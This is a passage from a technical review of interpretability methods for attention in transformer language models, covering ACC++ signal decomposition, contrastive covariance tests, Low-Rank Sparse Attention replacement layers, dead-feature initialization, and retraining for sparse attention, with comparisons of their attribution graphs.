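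The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight that uniform attention would give, or 0.075 to 0.125 with 20 tokens. Franco and colleagues chose this range because the observed attention weights showed a bend there, and they describe it as a heuristic. A lower threshold gives larger graphs. The procedure is greedy, so it may not find the smallest set of signals.

ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by rotating the stream vectors before applying the head's matrix, so one decomposition per head is enough for all distances between tokens. This works if the query and key matrices have full rank, as they did in the models studied.

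#### What the signals look like

To build a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, apply ACC++ to each attention choice among them, and continue with the components it finds. This takes a single run of the model, with no training and no contrasting prompts. The circuits for indirect object identification are much smaller than those from ACC:

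| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals use a single direction. Removing them changed the models' performance on the task far more than removing random signals did, although the residual stream barely changed.

The last column comes from an automated test. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from texts on which the signal was strong, and a language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts and some random ones. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the strong texts. This is a low bar, since for the median signal in Gemma-2 2B, about four in ten of the texts the judge accepted were random. The share of interpretable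 signals was also lowest in the largest of the three models, so it may be even lower in models a hundred times larger.

Where the descriptions work, they can explain differences that a list of heads wouldn't show. In GPT-2 Small, the same head copies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the sentence. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". This signal can't identify a name that comes first, and in that case the copying head uses more general signals for repeated structures.

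Similarly, in the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

If an MLP wrote the signal that attracted attention, an ACC++ circuit includes the MLP but not what caused it to write the signal. The circuit's edges also explain only why heads attended, not what content they copied. An attribution graph does nearly the reverse, since it traces content through the MLPs and treats attention patterns as fixed. Researchers could use the two side by side, but joining them would take further work because the nodes of an ACC++ circuit are components and those of an attribution graph are features.

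### Testing for a feature one already suspects

Sometimes a researcher has a specific question, such as whether a head looks for fruit. Lee and colleagues answer such questions by comparing averages. They collect many queries $q$ and pair each with a key $k_+$ that matches it in the chosen respect and a key $k_-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute the contrastive covariance

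$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_-^\top\big] .$$

Anything unrelated to the match contributes equally to both averages and cancels. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the feature in the queries and in the keys. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the feature takes up.

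Lee and colleagues first tried this on single attention heads that they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions to represent both separately. Otherwise, the head represented the properties in shared directions, and the estimates were wrong.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up a single dimension. When the researchers swapped the components along these dimensions between the keys of two items, much but not all of the attention moved from one item to the other, so the head must also use something else.

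The second task tests how a model binds things together. The prompt places nine objects in lettered boxes, then asks which box contains, say, the jam. A head can find the right box by the word "jam" or by the jam's place in the order of objects. In Llama, the order took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it.

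Researchers can also use these subspaces to roughly split each attention score. Lee and colleagues divide the query into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder, and compute what each adds to the score at every token. In one example, the order part pointed partly to one wrong box and the word part to another. Such mistakes are hard to see after the softmax. The remainder's contribution is the portion of the score that neither order nor the word explains. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one the researcher removes first.

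The method leaves the remainder unlabelled, because the researcher has to know what to look for before choosing the matching and non-matching keys. It also doesn't show which earlier features or components wrote the relevant information into the residual stream. For the banana prompts, an analyst could have used it to test whether a head compares objects with their colours, but only after guessing that the model makes this comparison.

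## Can attention layers be replaced or retrained so that they can be traced?

Methods that trace attention scores treat the model's own attention heads as the units to explain, but a head may not be a natural unit. To address this, researchers have tried replacing each attention layer with a large set of simpler heads, much as transcoders replace MLPs, or retraining the model so that its own heads read from very few tokens.

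### Attention superposition

A single attention head can take part in several behaviours, and it can share each of them with other heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to many unrelated concepts.

In a made-up example, two heads attend equally to names and dates. The first copies both at strength 1. The second copies names at strength 1 and dates at strength −1. Together they copy names at strength 2, and the dates cancel out. An analyst who studied either head alone would conclude that it carries information about dates, but the layer as a whole carries none.

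*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several signs that real models work this way. "Successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help to complete acronyms and compare numbers. An attempt to interpret GPT-2's attention heads failed for more than 90% of them. Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers find features that several heads write together.

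None of this is conclusive, since a head that nobody can interpret may just do something hard to describe. Luger and colleagues also looked for behaviours that become clear only across several heads, but had not confirmed any. If attention superposition is common, though, the feature pairs that contribute to one head's score mix several behaviours and don't fully explain any of them.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

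He and colleagues' remedy is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa layer receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict its output. It contains thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. If $w_v^h$ is the direction that head $h$ reads and $w_o^h$ the direction it writes, then

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{i,j}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

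The number $z_i^h$ is the head's activation at position $i$, and only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Lorsa computes the attention pattern $A^h$ from its own learned query and key weights. Training minimizes the squared distance between $\hat{y}_i$ and the original layer's output, and needs no sparsity penalty because the number of active heads is fixed.

A Lorsa head's output-value circuit moves only one direction, whereas an ordinary head's can move dozens at once. A Lorsa head therefore has a single activation per token, like a transcoder feature, and an analyst can label the head from the texts that activate it most. The terms of the sum over $j$ also show which earlier tokens the activation came from.

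He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, with 800 million tokens of text for each:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

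In Lorsa, each group of 64 or 128 heads shares one QK circuit. He et al. would have preferred to give each head its own one-dimensional QK circuit, so that few features could interact in it. But Lorsa's error rose sharply when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, possibly because deciding where to attend requires comparing many directions at once. An induction head, for example, has to match whatever the previous token was. Full-sized QK circuits take many parameters, so the heads have to share them.

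Sharing QK circuits weakens the claim that each Lorsa head is an independent unit. A group of Lorsa heads with one QK circuit is almost the same as an ordinary attention head with a limit on how many of its output directions are active. He and colleagues found that the heads in a group often do related but distinct things, and sometimes have no clear connection. They call this sharing a significant limitation.

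#### How accurate and how interpretable it is

In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when its QK weights started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original model's weights and were trained further, and 12.4% when the original weights were kept fixed. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK weights don't contain. But keeping the original weights fixed left only about one percentage point more of the variance unexplained, so they appear to be nearly sufficient.

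Lorsa's errors were generally larger than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layers, as expected, because Lorsa, like a transcoder, has the harder task. The two methods tended to have large errors in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. Some of the error may therefore come from a limitation that all sparse dictionaries share, such as missing rare features.

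To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each Lorsa head or autoencoder feature in Pythia-160M, then use the explanation to predict where the head or feature would be active. They did this for activations and for the tokens behind them in each of 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Scores fell in later layers for both methods. Lorsa heads were therefore about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features on this test, which covered only the smaller model.

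Some Lorsa heads are very specific. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", attending from a word such as "thank" to a "you" that followed the same word earlier. Two of the original heads in that layer share this behaviour almost equally.

In Llama, He and colleagues found a family of heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way. The final position therefore receives several overlapping facts about each number instead of the number itself, which resembles how transcoder features handle addition.

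#### Are the original heads the wrong units?

He and colleagues also used Lorsa to estimate how common attention superposition is. They calculated how much each original head in Pythia contributes to each Lorsa head, then counted how many original heads it takes to account for over 90% of the total. About half of the Lorsa heads need only one original head. A quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the remaining eighth need more. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share spread over several heads at about 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown.)

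If the breakdown is right, analysing single original heads would be adequate about half the time. But the figure depends on Lorsa having found the right units. Training could have split one behaviour of an original head across several Lorsa heads, or combined two behaviours in one Lorsa head.

Lorsa works on one layer at a time, so it would still split a behaviour that is spread over heads in different layers. Kamath and colleagues had to steer a large number of heads to control induction, which suggests that such behaviours may be common.

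### From a two-layer model to complete replacement

A graph can have interpretable nodes for every layer if it uses Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. He et al. first tried this on a two-layer transformer. They traced contributions back through Lorsa heads and transcoder features, and multiplied pairs of features through the QK circuits to explain why the heads attended where they did. The resulting graph contains the standard induction circuit, including the matching step that is missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

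The result shows that the parts can work together, but it is a weak test of the method because researchers already knew the mechanism and the model was too limited to produce interesting graphs that also involve transcoder features. He and colleagues looked in larger models for Lorsa heads that feed into one another's queries or keys, but their early attempts failed.

The same team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, later built what it calls complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate these models' graphs on Neuronpedia. Going by the labels in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa layer has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token. The graphs draw transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles.

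Representing Lorsa heads as nodes removes the sum over paths that makes ordinary edges hard to break down. With Lorsa's attention patterns held fixed, a feature $s$ at position $j$ contributes $a_s\, A_{i,j}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot d_s)$ to the activation of a Lorsa head at position $i$, where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $d_s$ its direction. If these three factors are 2, 0.9 and 0.6, the feature contributes 1.08 to the head. The head has its own edges to later features, so a path through several heads appears as a chain of nodes instead of being summed with other paths into a single edge.

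The fixed patterns still leave out why a head attended where it did, so the viewer adds this as a separate list for each Lorsa head. The list has two parts:

- Pairwise contributors are pairs of a query-side and a key-side feature, as in Kamath and colleagues' method.
- Marginal contributors are single features, ranked by their overall effect on the score.

A marginal total can look small when strong interactions of opposite sign cancel, so an analyst needs both lists.

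These explanations describe Lorsa's own QK circuits, not those of the original heads. Lorsa is trained only to match the original layer's output, so a Lorsa head could copy the right content but attend to a token for a different reason than the original heads did. Transcoders have the same weakness, but it matters more here because an analyst wants to learn why the original heads attend to a token. One could test an explanation by changing the same features where the original heads compute their attention scores, as Kamath and colleagues did for induction.

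Replacing attention also introduces a new kind of error. An ordinary attribution graph uses the model's own heads with their recorded patterns. These transmit information exactly, so attention adds no error. A graph with Lorsa needs extra error nodes for the difference between the true attention output and Lorsa's prediction. Lorsa leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, so that difference is typically about a third as long as the output's deviation from its average. Longer paths make the problem worse, as they do in Kamath and colleagues' graphs.

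Lin and colleagues illustrate the release with a graph for a prompt from Anthropic's work, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their announcement doesn't give error sizes or replacement scores, or compare the graph with one built from MLP features alone, so it is unclear whether the added nodes explain more of the model's computation than the added errors leave unexplained.

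### Why attention is hard to learn a dictionary for

Most heads in Lorsa layers never become active, which is one obstacle to improving these layers. He et al. saw the same problem in sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs, with every training setting they tried. But autoencoders of the same size trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream could have few such "dead" features.

A later OpenMOSS paper offers an explanation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention layers write to a rather small part of the residual stream. They collected 10 million output vectors per layer and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then computed the effective rank,

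$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

If the vectors vary equally in all directions, the effective rank equals the number of dimensions. For three directions with singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 1.9, because most of the variation lies along the first direction.

The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B, keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99% of the performance lost when the whole output was removed. The same recovery for the MLP output required 95% of its dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the matrix that combines the outputs of all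 heads in a layer, which shrinks some directions almost to nothing.

Training usually starts with features that point in random directions. If the data hardly vary along many of these directions, a feature can start so badly aligned with the data that it never activates, so it never learns and stays "dead". In a published collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1-8B, those trained on the activations with the lowest effective rank had the most dead features. These activations included the outputs of the last two MLP layers, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

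The proposed remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only how the features are initialized, by projecting each random starting feature onto the main directions of variation in the data. In an autoencoder with a million features on Llama's attention outputs, this and a different optimizer together reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. They also lowered the reconstruction error, which suggests that the revived features help reconstruct the outputs.

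Wang and colleagues report that their initialization also reduces dead units in Lorsa and transcoders. This would make a Lorsa layer of a given size more useful, since most of the 512 million parameters in each Llama layer may otherwise go unused. Lorsa would still need shared QK circuits because of the number of dimensions that queries and keys require.

### Training the model to attend to less

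Draye and colleagues changed the model instead of building a replacement for part of it. They start from a trained transformer and add a gate for each pair of positions in each head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the same query and key as the attention score, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Continued training then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,[\text{open gates in layer } \ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau ,$$

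where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token and $\tau$ is a limit close to the original model's loss. When the loss is below the limit, training pushes harder for closed gates, and when it is above the limit, training eases off.

The gates are necessary because ordinary softmax attention weights always sum to 1. A head therefore has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful, and many heads put this weight on the first token. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token was near zero from the sixth layer on.

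GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 64-token passages, so 0.22% is fewer than ten connected pairs of positions per head per passage.

#### What this does to attribution graphs

Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original GPT-2 and the sparse version, and built ten pruned attribution graphs for tasks such as naming the indirect object or choosing a later year. To measure how much of an edge depends on one attention component, they recomputed the edge with that component blocked and took the difference. They then counted how many components were needed to reach 90% of the cumulative attribution.

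On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (one head attending from one position to another) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating a graph took minutes instead of hours, because pairs with closed gates contribute nothing and can be skipped.

For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', the graph has edges from features for "large" directly to the output "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of this effect, compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from "large" and wrote at the last position. With only five heads to examine, Draye and colleagues could look for the features that made them attend to "large". These were mainly features for words in quotation marks on the attending side, and features for "large" and for opposites on the attended side.

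Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of the French prompt, and the two share the idea that a few heads turn a word into its opposite. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the influential "opposite" features were at the attending position. How the computation is divided may vary between models, and retraining may also have changed it in GPT-2.

Sparse attention leaves fewer components to explain, but the graphs still treat attention as fixed, so an analyst has to examine queries and keys separately. A closed gate can also hide an influence, because the token it blocks still takes a share of the softmax weight. Suppose the softmax gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens and the gate for the second is closed. The head then copies 0.7 of the first token's value and nothing from the second. If a feature raises the second token's score until the weights are equal,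 the head copies only 0.5 of the first token's value, even though the second gate stays closed.

#### What it costs

Performance fell only slightly. Draye and colleagues set the limit on the loss at 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 originally, and at 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. The final losses were within 0.01 of these limits. An increase of 0.02 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 means that it falls by about 4%. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a set of standard benchmarks.

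Both models worked with short texts, up to 512 tokens for OLMo. In a preliminary test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens, the sparse version found hidden information as reliably as a model with ordinary attention. Retraining took 7 days on one H100 processor for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo. A university group could afford this, but would have to repeat it for every model.

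#### Is it still the same model?

The graph now explains a different model. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aim to reorganize the computation into something simpler, not to preserve the original mechanism. They found that, on two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

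An explanation of the sparse GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence about where the original attends, even though the two models predict text almost equally well. Analysing a retrained copy won't establish why a model already in use gave a particular answer. If a developer deploys the sparse version instead, the explanation applies to the model in use, but that model has a slightly higher loss.

Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would have even simpler circuits. OpenAI has tried the related idea of using sparse weights, rather than sparse attention, in a model trained on Python code. Lin and colleagues published a viewer for that model's MLPs but caution that the work isn't fully validated.

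### How the two routes compare

| | Replacing attention with Lorsa | Retraining for sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model explained | The original | A retrained version |
| What becomes visible | Which Lorsa heads carried the information and which feature pairs drew their attention | Which few heads and token pairs carried an edge |
| What is added | Reconstruction errors for attention | A slightly higher loss and a changed mechanism |
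| Largest model for the basic method | Llama 3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
| Largest model with attribution graphs | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) |

Both methods work on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their attribution graphs come from much smaller models. Draye and colleagues judged that training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would take too much compute, so the reductions of 16.1 and 3.4 times apply only to GPT-2. For OLMo, they had only circuits made up of whole heads and their connections. These circuits were also smaller after retraining.

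Lorsa addresses attention superposition more directly than sparse training does, because its heads can combine parts of several original heads. Sparse training keeps the original number of heads and doesn't guarantee that each has a single role, but with so few open connections, a head is less able to do several things on the same prompt.

Neither method removes the MLP transcoders' errors. On the World War II question, a Lorsa graph could show how the answer's label reached the final position without explaining where the "correct answer" feature came from.

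Neither He et al. nor Draye et al. report comparing a run with frozen attention to one with free attention, which would best measure the gain. If the new graphs capture why heads attend where they do, they should predict how the two runs differ.
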